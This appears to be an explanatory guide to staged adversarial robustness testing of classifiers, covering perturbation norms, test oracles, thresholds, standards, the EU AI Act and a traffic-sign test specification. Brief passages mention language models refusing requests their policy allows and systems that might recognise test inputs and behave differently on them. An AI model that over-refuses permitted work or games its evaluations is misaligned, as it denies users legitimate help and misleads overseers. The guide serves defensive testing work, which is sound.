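# Staged adversarial testing of AI systems: input perturbation, boundary probing and attack testing

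## What the three stages test and the ideas they share

Staged adversarial testing examines a machine-learning model by altering its inputs with increasing intent to do harm. The tester first makes changes at random or by a fixed rule and counts the errors, then looks for where the model's output switches from one answer to another. Finally, the tester acts as an attacker and searches for the worst input that the rules of the test allow. People run such tests on spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models. The tests are easiest to learn on image classifiers, because a pixel is a number and a small change to a picture has an obvious meaning.

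In *PRBench*, a benchmark of how training methods affect robustness, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one such classifier. It is a ResNet-18, a common and fairly small neural network, and it sorts the pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. A tester who worries that altered pictures will get wrong labels can ask how often the network fails under ordinary disturbance, where its answer changes, and whether anyone can find a failing input within a stated limit.

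The answers can differ greatly. The network labelled 94.85% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. When the team added random noise of up to 8/255 of the brightness range to every value in those correctly labelled pictures, the label stayed right 97.64% of the time. When they searched for harmful noise with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attack programs, accuracy was 0.0%. This means that for practically every picture, the label changes somewhere within the attack's limit.

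### Scores, loss, gradient and boundary

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the input is 3,072 numbers, the red, green and blue brightness of 1,024 pixels, which testers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The network turns these into ten class scores, or logits, and the label is the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow the usual practice of treating these numbers as probabilities.

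An invented classifier with three pixels and two classes is small enough to work through by hand. Let the picture be x = (0.5, 0.6, 0.4), let the right label be "cat", and let the scores be

cat score = 2x₁ + 2x₃

dog score = x₂ + 0.6

The cat score is 1.8 and the dog score is 1.2, so the classifier returns "cat". The softmax turns the lead of 0.6 into a probability of about 0.65.

The loss measures how badly the output misses the right label. The most common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right class. It is 0.44 here and would be 0.69 if the two classes were tied. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters. An attacker raises it by altering the input, with the parameters unchanged.

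The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows how an attacker can change each pixel to raise the loss. It is a list of slopes, one for each pixel, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. For the toy picture, the gradient is roughly (−0.71, +0.35, −0.71), so darkening the first and third pixels and brightening the second raises the loss. A real network has thousands of slopes, but backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds them all with little computation.

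The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's top-scoring class changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, define it for each pair of classes as the inputs on which the two have equal scores. In the toy case, the boundary is the flat plane 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ = 0.6. A neural network's boundary generally curves and is too complicated to write in one line.

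### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation is a change to an input that should not change the correct answer, or should change it in a known way. To say that a perturbation is small, the tester needs a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one size. Four are in common use:

- ℓ0 counts the entries that changed at all. (It is a norm only by courtesy, since doubling a perturbation does not double it.)
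- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

Two perturbations of the toy picture show how much the choice matters. Each removes the cat's lead of 0.6, which puts the picture exactly on the decision boundary.

| Norm | Change (−0.3, 0, 0) | Change (−0.12, +0.12, −0.12) |
|---|---|---|
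| ℓ0 | 1 | 3 |
| ℓ1 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| ℓ2 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The first change is smaller when measured by ℓ0 or ℓ1, and the second is smaller when measured by ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The budget, written ε, is the largest size of change the test allows. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 allows the second change but not the first, while an ℓ0 budget of one pixel allows only the first.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives one principled basis for choosing an ℓ∞ budget. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, and there is no good reason for a classifier to respond to differences that small. Budgets such as 8/255 are well above that threshold and have a looser justification, which is that people still recognise the picture. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, acknowledged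 that no such measure perfectly captures human judgements of similarity.

Papers and tools also use different formulas to measure the size of a perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the square root of the mean squared change. On a 28-by-28-pixel picture, a perturbation that measures 0.058 by that formula has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.6. The formulas in *Foolbox* (2017), a Python library for robustness tests, include a mean squared distance, which for the same perturbation is about 0.0034. All three numbers are correct, but confusing them can cause an error of a factor of hundreds. A tool's formula and pixel scale are therefore worth checking, especially because many tools no longer get updates. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, found 28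 open-source robustness tools on GitHub, of which only five were active in January 2026, meaning they had at least one commit in the previous 180 days.

The tester's access to the model matters as well as the size of the change. In white-box testing, the tester has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In black-box testing, the tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Carlini and Wagner assumed white-box access and called this conservative and realistic, because an attacker who can only query a model may train a substitute and use attacks developed on it against the original. However, the Alan Turing Institute's guide *Adversarial Robustness Testing* lists poor transfer between models as a common limitation. Szegedy and colleagues tested examples built against one handwriting classifier on five others and found error rates from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair.

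### The three quantities

Each stage can be reduced to one number per input. In the notation used here, f(x) is the label the model returns for input x, y is the correct label, L is the loss and ‖·‖ is the chosen norm.

The **failure probability** in stage one is p(x) = Pr[ f(x + δ) ≠ y ], where δ is a random perturbation drawn from a chosen distribution D.

**Boundary distance** (stage two): d(x) = the smallest ‖r‖ for which f(x + r) ≠ f(x), counting a tie as a change.

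**Worst-case loss** (stage three): M(x) = the largest value of L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Each can be calculated exactly for the toy picture. If every pixel receives independent uniform noise between −0.15 and +0.15, the label changes with probability p = 1/192, or about 0.5%. The boundary distance is 0.12 in ℓ∞ and 0.20 in ℓ2. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, the worst perturbation is (−0.15, +0.15, −0.15), which lowers the cat score to 1.2, raises the dog score to 1.35 and increases the loss from 0.44 to 0.77. If the noise and the budget are both reduced to 0.10, the failure probability is zero and no attack can succeed. The boundary distance is still 0.12 in ℓ∞, because it does not depend on either.

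Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proposed the first quantity as a measure of robustness in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They objected that checking only whether a failing input exists gives no idea of *how* robust a network is when one does. Most applications also tolerate some risk, so a failure probability below a threshold may be enough for an operator. The distribution D can also cover inputs other than noisy versions of a picture. In one of their examples, a network gives steering advice to an unmanned aircraft. Its inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and failures correspond to collisions.

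The weakness of this measure is that the result depends heavily on the choice of D. For the CIFAR-10 network above, noise with a radius of 0.12 left 47.07% of the answers right when it was uniform, 30.6% when it was Gaussian and 29.79% when it followed a Laplace distribution. Results also vary widely under realistic disturbances. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested a ResNet-18 with 90.68% clean accuracy on images of colorectal tissue. The probability of a right answer was 77.03% under changes of colour saturation, 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. A failure probability therefore means very little without its distribution, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, note that in practice the tester seldom knows the true distribution.

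Boundary distance requires only a norm, not a distribution or a budget. Fawzi and colleagues define it through the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong, so a picture that the model already misclassifies can still have a large boundary distance. Testers usually either drop such pictures or score them as zero. Webb and colleagues raise a second limitation, which is that the distance to the nearest failure is a poor guide to how common failures are, since a small region of wrong answers and a large one can begin at the same distance.

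The third quantity is the inner half of a formula in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The formula describes robust training as a contest in which an attacker chooses the perturbation that maximises the loss and the trainer chooses the parameters that minimise the result. Testing keeps the parameters fixed and carries out only the attacker's half. It uses loss in place of error because a gradient search needs a quantity that changes gradually. If there are only two classes, the label is wrong whenever the loss is above 0.69 and right whenever it is below. With ten classes, a right answer can have a higher loss than a wrong one. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. Its answer is right, but the loss is higher than if it had given the correct class 0.45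 and a wrong class 0.5. The tester therefore still has to check the label after maximising the loss.

If the boundary distance and the budget ε are measured in the same norm, a distance greater than ε means that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer. For a picture that the model gets right, it therefore passes stage three, and also stage one for any noise that stays inside the budget. Conversely, if no perturbation within the budget changes a right answer, the boundary distance must be greater than ε. Passing stage one does not guarantee such a distance, because random draws can miss failing inputs that exist. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) defines the failure probability as the chance that a draw from the noise distribution D is an adversarial example, which is zero if D can produce none.

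Wang and colleagues proved a general result about the worst-case score, which is the share of inputs for which no allowed perturbation causes an error. This score can never exceed the average probability of a right answer under random perturbations from the same allowed set. An input that survives every allowed perturbation has a probability of 1, so it adds the same amount to both measures. Every other input adds 0 to the worst-case score, and its probability cannot be lower than that. They also showed that the two measures are equal if the tester can pick the most damaging distribution, including one that puts all its weight on a single perturbation. In this sense, stage three is stage one with an attacker choosing the perturbations.

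All of this concerns the true quantities, which a finite test can only approximate. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) defines adversarial robustness as the absence of any failing input, and separately defines the failure of a particular attack, which means only that one search found no failing input. Testers report the second but are often tempted to claim the first. Failure probabilities have a milder version of this problem, since a sample gives only an estimate with an error margin. According to Carlini and Wagner, a successful attack puts an upper bound on robustness, but only a proof provides a lower bound.

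Results for a whole test set are averages, but not always over the same pictures. In *PRBench*, accuracy under attack is a share of all test pictures, while the probability under noise is a mean over only the pictures that the model classified correctly to begin with. A mean can also hide a minority of poor results. The mean probability under noise was 97.64%, but only 89.82% of those pictures kept the right label in at least 99% of noise draws. Distances to the boundary can likewise be summarised by the average or the worst case. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness as the average distance to the boundary, whereas the margin of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, is the smallest distance over the training points.

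### Where the stages come from

Stage one descends from random testing of ordinary software. Programmers in the 1950s fed their programs punched cards pulled from the trash. The modern form dates from 1988, when Barton Miller at the University of Wisconsin had a class bombard UNIX utilities with random input, and the students crashed between a quarter and a third of the utilities they tried. Miller named the method fuzzing. Later fuzzers often start from valid files and mutate them, which is much closer to how a tester alters a photograph to test a classifier. ("Mutation testing" usually means altering the *program* to see whether its tests detect the change.) Any such test needs a test oracle, the rule that decides whether an output passes or fails. Miller's students had an easy one, because they could count any crash or hang as a failure. A misled classifier does not crash, so the tester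 has to supply the right answer or a reason why the answer should not have changed.

Stage two resembles boundary-value analysis, a standard technique in software testing. The tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then tests on both sides of each dividing line, because faults tend to occur near these lines. In *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020) observe that the technique helps little when no specification defines the lines. They propose finding them by running the program on pairs of inputs, dividing the difference between the outputs by the difference between the inputs, and looking where the ratio is high. A classifier is an extreme case, since no specification defines which pixel values make a cat, and tests of its decision boundary also start from its outputs.

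Stage three comes from security testing, in which a hired expert attacks a system as a criminal would. In machine learning, researchers had noted by 2004 that spammers could defeat simple filters by adding "good" words to their messages, and around 2013 Battista Biggio and others were using gradients to evade classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues identified the problem in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial example". They looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found one that was hard to see for every network and every picture they studied. Handwritten digits under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them were still classified correctly 51% of the time, while perturbations built for a particular network, with about a sixteenth of that spread, reduced its accuracy to zero.

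Strictly speaking, they were searching for the distance to the boundary. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the budget in advance and used the gradient to raise the loss as much as possible within it, which is the stage three problem. The two lines of work have shared methods ever since, and the same attack program can often be used for either.

The order of the stages is a convention that testers have put together from these fields, and no standard prescribes it. Published work more often makes a single distinction, as Owotogbe and colleagues do between adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate changes meant to mislead a model, and non-adversarial robustness, which concerns changes such as sensor noise, weather and compression. Testers still have a practical reason to go from the first stage to the third, because the later stages demand more. Random perturbation needs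 a distribution and many runs of the model. An attack needs a norm, a budget, an account of what the attacker knows, and much more computing. According to the Alan Turing Institute, strong attacks often take 10 to 100 times as much computing as ordinary use. A team that mainly fears a determined attacker may sensibly begin with attack testing.

### Three meanings of "boundary"

Practitioners use the word "boundary" for three different things, and a report that a model "passed boundary testing" may refer to any of them.

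In stage two, "boundary" means the decision boundary, which is a property of the current model. Nobody sets its position directly, and testers find it by running the model.

Engineers also use "boundary" to mean the limits of the conditions a system is meant to handle, such as the dimmest light, the strongest blur or the oldest scanner. People set these limits and should write them down, because the meaning of many stage-one results depends on them. The 40.20% that Zhang and colleagues measured on motion-blurred tissue images is a serious defect if the laboratory's scanners produce such blur, but matters much less if the laboratory rejects blurred slides before the classifier runs. An image's distance from these limits does not determine its distance from the decision boundary. A sharp, well-lit image in the middle of the intended conditions may be very close to the decision boundary, while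 a murky one at the edge of those conditions may be far from it.

The third meaning is the limit of what a policy permits, and it comes up mostly with language models. A company may allow its model to discuss the history of nerve agents but forbid it to give a recipe. This limit is a written rule, whereas the model's refusal boundary, the region of prompts in which it switches between refusing and complying, describes its behaviour, as a classifier's decision boundary does. The two may differ, so the model may refuse requests the policy allows, comply with requests it forbids, or do both.

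Dobslaw and colleagues distinguish *expected* boundaries, which come from a specification or its analysis, from *actual* boundaries, which arise from the implementation. They define boundary-value testing as checking whether the two coincide. Their example is the date library of the programming language Julia, whose function for the latest possible date returned 31 December of a year with fifteen digits, even though the library also accepted the following day. Operating limits and policy lines are expected boundaries in this sense, and decision and refusal boundaries are actual ones. When the two differ, either may be wrong. Dobslaw and colleagues note that a mismatch sometimes shows that the description needs correcting rather than the software. Likewise, when a model refuses a request that its policy allows, the policy may need correcting because it should never have allowed the request.

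## Before testing: setting the domain, the pass rule and the attacker

A tester can turn many failures into passes without changing the model, by leaving out the foggiest images, tolerating a larger loss of accuracy, or deciding that no real attacker would go to so much trouble. Any of these choices may be reasonable, but they are credible only if the tester made them before seeing the results. The tester therefore needs to write down five decisions before the first run: the domain of use, the perturbations expected in it, the behaviour required of the model, the threshold for a pass, and the threat model (what an attacker wants, knows and may change).

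The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) recommends much the same order in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), an overview of robustness assessment for neural networks. Testers first state their goals, metrics and decision criteria. They then plan and run the tests, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether the model passes. If it falls short, they return to an earlier step, where they may change the metrics. Changing a badly chosen metric is sensible, but a team could also adjust the test until the model passes, so it needs to record when and why it made each change.

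### The domain and its perturbations

The domain is the range of inputs that the makers intend the system to handle. ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks that ISO (2025) circulated for comment in December 2025, requires testers to document the domain. One of its examples is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background talk, a cheap microphone and rare loan words from English all belong to the domain, but Austrian German does not. Testing on Austrian speakers can still help buyers judge how the product would perform in Austria. Performance can also change when no single recording is unusual, for instance if the makers assumed equal numbers of men and women but 80% of the actual speakers are men.

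Testers can list the perturbations in two ways. Working from the top down, they divide the domain into parts, such as weather, lighting and road conditions for a car, and consider what could vary in each. Working from the bottom up, they collect failures from the field and look for disturbances nobody had anticipated. The draft recommends the first method at the start of a project and the second as development goes on. It also requires testing meaningful combinations of perturbations, since a model may work with either dim light or blur alone but fail when they occur together.

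The draft's wording may still change, because ISO still lists it as under development. Voting on it had closed by 28 April 2026, according to ISO's stage codes.

### Deciding whether an answer is wrong

A test oracle, or pass rule, is harder to supply for machine learning than for most software because nobody knows all the right answers in advance. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (latest edition July 2024), a technical report from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), lists this "oracle problem" among the difficulties. The report treats oracles separately from the methods that generate test inputs and from adequacy criteria, which measure how thorough the testing has been. One such criterion is neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate. The separation matters because even a powerful search for failures is of little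 use if the oracle does not detect them.

The report describes three main ways to address the problem. The first is a **metamorphic relation**, a rule that links the outputs for two related inputs. ETSI's simplest example is the sine function, for which sin(x) = sin(x + 2π). A tester who does not know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.3 and 1.3 + 2π. Similarly, a classifier should give a traffic sign the same label after the tester dims the picture. Some relations require the answer to change in a known way. For example, if the tester mirrors a "turn left" sign, the label should change to "turn right". For a program that judges the mood of a text, the ISO draft suggests adding a positive phrase to the text and checking that the program's confidence in a positive mood does not fall by more than a set amount.

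Such relations test consistency, which is weaker than correctness. A classifier that answers "stop" to every picture passes the dimming test. ETSI's procedure avoids this by starting from test cases that the system already passes, but the tester then needs the right answers for those cases. Without those answers, a broken relation still proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but an intact relation is little evidence that either is right.

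The second way is to compare models, a method software engineers call differential testing. The tester gives the same input to the system and to a reference system that does the same job, and treats a disagreement as a suspected fault. ETSI warns that the reference may be the one that is wrong. The tester will also miss any error that both systems make. Shared errors are a particular problem in attack testing, because adversarial examples built for one network often fool others too.

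The third is a statistical oracle, which judges a batch of outputs against known properties of the data. Suppose a survey shows that 2.5% of the signs on a route are stop signs, and the classifier finds 45 among 1,000 unlabelled pictures. If the pictures are independent, a perfect classifier would find about 25, with a standard deviation of about 5. An excess of four standard deviations is strong evidence of a fault, but it does not show which pictures the classifier got wrong. The oracle also cannot detect errors that cancel out, such as one missed stop sign for every false one.

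### Perturbations that change the right answer

The dimming test assumes that a person could still read the sign. ETSI builds this assumption into its definition of a perturbation, a "semantically meaningless modification of an input", but the formulas for blur and noise don't guarantee it. If the tester blurs a 30 km/h sign until it could as easily be an 80, the oracle still records a failure whenever the model outputs "80". This is a false failure, because the image no longer shows which number is correct.

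A large enough perturbation budget makes any model fail. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier can return only one label for that grey picture, so it is wrong for every picture from another class. CIFAR-10's test set has ten classes of equal size, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 10% on it at that budget.

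Milder perturbations produce a mixture of real and false failures. Let u be the share of altered pictures that have lost their original meaning, e the model's error rate on the rest, and q the rate at which the oracle records failures on the meaningless ones. The measured failure rate is

(1 − u)e + uq.

With u = 5%, e = 2% and q = 90%, the recorded failure rate is 6.4%. Seven in ten of the recorded failures are false, so the model appears to fail about three times as often as it does.

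To set the maximum severity, the team can have people label a sample of altered pictures at each severity, without seeing the originals or the model's answers. The maximum is the highest severity at which they still agree with the original labels. This needs to be done before the test, because a team that reviews only the failures will be tempted to excuse them. If the maximum is too low, the test leaves out conditions that people handle easily.

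### Required behaviour and thresholds

The ISO draft sets out four properties that a tester can require. The same four appear in the series' earlier published part on formal methods (ISO, 2023), which gives a criterion for each.

- **Stability** means that the output does not change under the perturbation.
- **Sensitivity** concerns how far the output or the model's confidence moves, and the tester sets the limit.
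- **Relevance** concerns which parts of the input influenced the output, for example whether the model used the digits on a sign or the trees behind it.
- **Reachability** concerns a system that acts repeatedly, and whether its sequence of actions can lead to a specified set of states, such as a car leaving its lane.

For a classifier tested on its own, stability and sensitivity are the practical choices. Relevance depends on a person's interpretation of one input at a time, which the draft notes is hard to generalise. Reachability requires whole sequences of inputs, and a sample can easily miss the few that lead to a bad outcome, so the draft recommends testing reachability statistically only when the output space is small.

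The tester then chooses which measure to use. The draft has two main ones. The performance drop is the difference between the scores under normal and abnormal conditions, and the direct failure rate is the share of individual tests that fail. A model can pass on one and fail on the other. Suppose a classifier reads 960 of 1,000 signs correctly, and 930 after the tester adds artificial fog. The performance drop is 3 percentage points. If 50 right answers became wrong, 20 wrong answers became right and the other 20 errors stayed the same, the fog changed 70 answers, so the direct failure rate for stability is 7%. With a threshold of 5 percentage points for the drop and 5% for the failure rate, the classifier passes only on the drop.

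The two measures also need different data. To measure a performance drop, the tester needs the right answers but can use unmatched inputs, such as summer pictures and a separate collection from winter. Measuring stability directly as a failure rate requires matched pairs, though the tester doesn't need to know the right answers. Another weakness of the drop is that it favours poor models, because a classifier that falls from 60% to 59% has a smaller drop than one that falls from 96% to 93%. A threshold for the drop therefore needs to be combined with a minimum accuracy.

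For both measures, the draft supplies no numerical thresholds but requires the tester to set one before the assessment and justify it by the task, the domain, the context of use and accepted good practice. If the team cannot set a threshold when the project starts, it must do so during development, using a baseline evaluation of the model. That is practical, but a threshold based on the model's own results may reflect what the model already does instead of what its users need.

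Under the draft's rule, a model passes if its measured failure rate is below the threshold, which makes small tests easy to pass by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 3% has a 19% chance of failing at most once in 100 independent tests, and so of passing a 2% threshold. A stricter rule requires the upper end of a confidence interval to be below the threshold, so the tester must run more tests or make a weaker claim.

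Two of the draft's other measures, one based on how well a model separates the classes and the other on the curvature of its outputs, have no absolute threshold. The draft permits them only for comparing models.

### Describing the attacker

The ISO draft has little on attackers. Its clause on adversarial robustness is two sentences long and recommends measuring the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation. The ETSI report is more useful. Its table classifies about twenty attack techniques by how much the attacker knows, whether the attacker can force a chosen wrong answer or only some wrong answer, and which norms limit the perturbation. Twelve are white-box and the rest are black-box.

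A threat model needs an entry for each of these, along with the number of queries the attacker can make. The right limit on the change depends on whether a person will inspect the input. ETSI says small perturbations are preferred because people are less likely to notice them. That reason applies to a picture that a person will review, but hardly anyone inspects road signs, so an attacker may use a sticker in plain view. A limit on the sticker's area and position describes this attacker better than an ℓ∞ bound over the whole picture.

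ETSI also warns testers to make sure the system does not recognise the test's adversarial examples and treat them differently from ordinary inputs. One precaution is to withhold some of the attack inputs from the developers.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers both accidental disturbance and attack. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems apply to listed uses in fields such as education, employment and law enforcement, and to AI in certain regulated products. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised people to exploit their vulnerabilities,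 including, where appropriate, through technical measures that address adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction between non-adversarial and adversarial causes of unintended outputs.

The article sets no numerical threshold and prescribes no test. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods, and the Commission is to encourage their development. Other governments also avoid numerical thresholds. *Statement 28* of an Australian government standard requires agencies to test with harmful inputs, edge cases and extreme conditions, but only recommends adversarial testing.

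Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment only in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027.

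Even after those dates, Article 15 will not directly bind the maker of a traffic-sign classifier for cars. Motor vehicles are in Section B of the act's first annex, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) shows. Only a few of the act's provisions apply to that section, and Article 15 is not among them, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The requirements will reach the maker indirectly, because the act's final provisions, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII*, oblige lawmakers to take them into account when writing rules under the sector's own legislation.

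### Should everyone use the same threshold?

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that no general standard can set how robust a system must be. In their view, a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which perturbations the system must withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. A filter that selects safe videos for children should let through very little harmful material, even if it rejects many harmless videos. A shop that wants to catch thieves may accept false alarms. The tolerable loss of performance should be smaller where errors are more dangerous, as in clinical decisions.

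Their main illustration is a pair of medical classifiers. Researchers tested one, which detects kidney cancer in tissue images, with six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and researchers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Although both networks classify medical images, the tests have almost nothing in common. This is good evidence that the choice of perturbations must depend on context, but weaker evidence about thresholds, because the comparison doesn't involve any.

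There is a reasonable case for common thresholds, because a maker who chooses both the test and the pass mark can choose easy ones, and buyers cannot compare products that passed different tests. Common thresholds would also spare small companies the work of interpreting vague requirements. Tamponi and colleagues accept that general standards may be more efficient to develop and maintain, and they worry that vague ones will lead to superficial compliance. The EU already sets common requirements for narrow functions in cars. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets test procedures and technical requirements for intelligent speed assistance, which helps drivers keep to the speed limit.

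A common pass threshold is meaningful only if everyone also uses the same pictures, perturbations and severities. Regulators can arrange that for speed-sign readers, but hardly for all high-risk AI at once, so thresholds shared within one type of product seem the most defensible. Tamponi and colleagues' proposal is compatible with such thresholds. General standards would set principles and vocabulary, more specific ones would cover each domain, and a regularly updated repository would collect methods and benchmarks. Until such standards exist, each team has to set and justify its own thresholds.

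### A specification for a traffic-sign classifier

In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) also use traffic signs as their example, because both nature and attackers can disturb them. They point out that nobody can yet give broad guarantees for inputs that differ significantly from the training data, which is a good reason to limit the domain explicitly. The specification below is invented, and its numbers illustrate the level of detail needed and are not recommendations. The classifier receives a cropped camera picture of a sign and returns either one of 43 labels or "no reading". The car shows the result on the dashboard.

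| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Domain | Permanent signs on German public roads, by day or night, at least 32 pixels wide in the picture. Electronic signs and signs more than half hidden are outside the domain. |
| Perturbations | Brightness from 0.4 to 1.5 times the original; motion blur up to 5 pixels; rotation up to 10 degrees. Each alone, then brightness with blur. |
| Maximum severity | Three people label 300 pictures at the limits above. If the majority label differs from the original on more than 1%, the team lowers the limits before testing. |
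| Required behaviour | The correct label. "No reading" is not a misreading, but the team counts it separately. |
| Oracle | Human labels for the main test set. For unlabelled road pictures, the label must not change under the perturbations, and mirrored left and right arrows must swap labels. |
| Threshold, ordinary conditions | At least 97% correct on unaltered pictures. Under each perturbation, fewer than 2% misread, fewer than 5% without a reading, and fewer than 0.1% of speed limits read as a higher limit. |
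| Threshold, new conditions | Accuracy on a separate set of winter pictures at most 3 percentage points lower. |
| Statistical rule | The upper end of a 95% confidence interval must be below each limit on errors or on the drop, and the lower end above the minimum accuracy. |
| Threat model | The attacker wants a stop sign to get another label or a speed limit to read higher, has a copy of the model, and may put stickers on up to 10% of the sign's face. The attacker cannot alter the camera or software. Up to 10,000 queries per sign. |
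| Threshold, attack | The attack succeeds on fewer than 5% of 400 signs, all of which the model reads correctly without stickers. |
| Repeat the tests | After any change of camera, model or processor, and every year on new road pictures. |

The 2% limit is based on an estimate of how often a driver would see a misreading. If a driver passes 50 speed-limit signs a day and one of them is blurred by motion, a 2% error rate produces a misreading about once in 50 days. A driver can probably tolerate that on a dashboard display. The same rate would be hard to defend if the car set its own speed from the reading, even with the same classifier and test pictures. The limit on readings that are too high is stricter because those errors encourage speeding. At 0.1%, the same driver would see one about every 1,000 days.

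"No reading" has its own limit because refusing to answer can be safe. The ISO draft accepts that a system may achieve robustness by detecting a disturbance and handing over to an operator. But without a limit, the classifier could avoid every misreading by never answering.

The last row covers changes that seem harmless, such as storing a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on a cheaper processor. Makers often do this, and the draft advises checking that the model still meets the thresholds afterwards. The attack threshold may be too strict for any classifier that works from a single picture. In that case, the team can add another safeguard, such as comparing each reading with a map, and test the combined system against the same 5% threshold.

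## Stage one: perturbing inputs and counting failures

Once the team has settled the perturbations and thresholds, the tester alters inputs, runs the model on them and counts the failures. The work is simple, but the results are only useful if the tester can trace each failure to a particular perturbation. A workable order is:

1. Run the model on the unaltered inputs and save every output, not only the overall accuracy.
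2. Choose the types of perturbation and several severities of each, up to the maximum that people can still read.
3. Apply one type at a time, and save the random seed so that others can rebuild the same altered inputs.
4. Apply the combinations that are likely to occur in use.
5. Run the model with the same resizing, cropping and other preparation as in the finished product.
6. Score each output with the test oracle.
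7. Report the failures for each type, severity and important class before calculating any average.

Two quick checks can expose mistakes in the test itself. The first is to run the perturbation at zero severity, which should reproduce the original outputs exactly. If it doesn't, the test software is changing the inputs in some other way, for example by saving them in a different format. The second is to look at a few dozen altered inputs, because errors such as swapped colour channels are easy to see.

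Nobody can test every combination. Fifteen perturbation types at five severities make 75 single settings, but pairing each type with every other at every severity makes 2,625 more. The tester therefore needs a reason for each pair they choose. The traffic-sign specification combines brightness with motion blur because cameras use longer exposures in dim light. The order of application also matters. In a camera, movement blurs the light before it reaches the sensor, the sensor then adds noise, and compression comes last. If the tester adds noise before blur, the blur will smooth much of the noise away and make the test easier.

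### Pictures

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in text. They altered the pictures in 49 ways. Forty-two of these had three severities and seven, such as mirroring, were simply on or off, which makes 133 settings. Some of the severities were:

| Perturbation | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
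| Gaussian noise (standard deviation, pixels scaled 0 to 1) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Gaussian blur (radius in pixels) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Fog (opacity) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| JPEG compression (quality setting) | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Rotation (degrees) | 5 | 15 | 30 |

Such settings do not carry over from one product to another. A blur radius of 2.5 pixels is slight on a large photograph but could make a 32-pixel traffic sign unreadable. Rotating a picture leaves black triangles in the corners, and a model may react to those instead of the tilt. Cropping both the original and the rotated picture to the same central area avoids this.

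The main comparison covered nine open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. On 869 questions from the MMBench collection, they answered between 85.3% and 90.7% correctly with unaltered pictures. Heavy compression, at JPEG quality 20, lowered the accuracy of the three Qwen models by an average of only 0.3 percentage points. Their accuracy fell by 7.0 points with the mildest "glass blur", which imitates frosted glass, and by almost 29 points with the strongest "upsampling", which enlarges the picture by interpolation.

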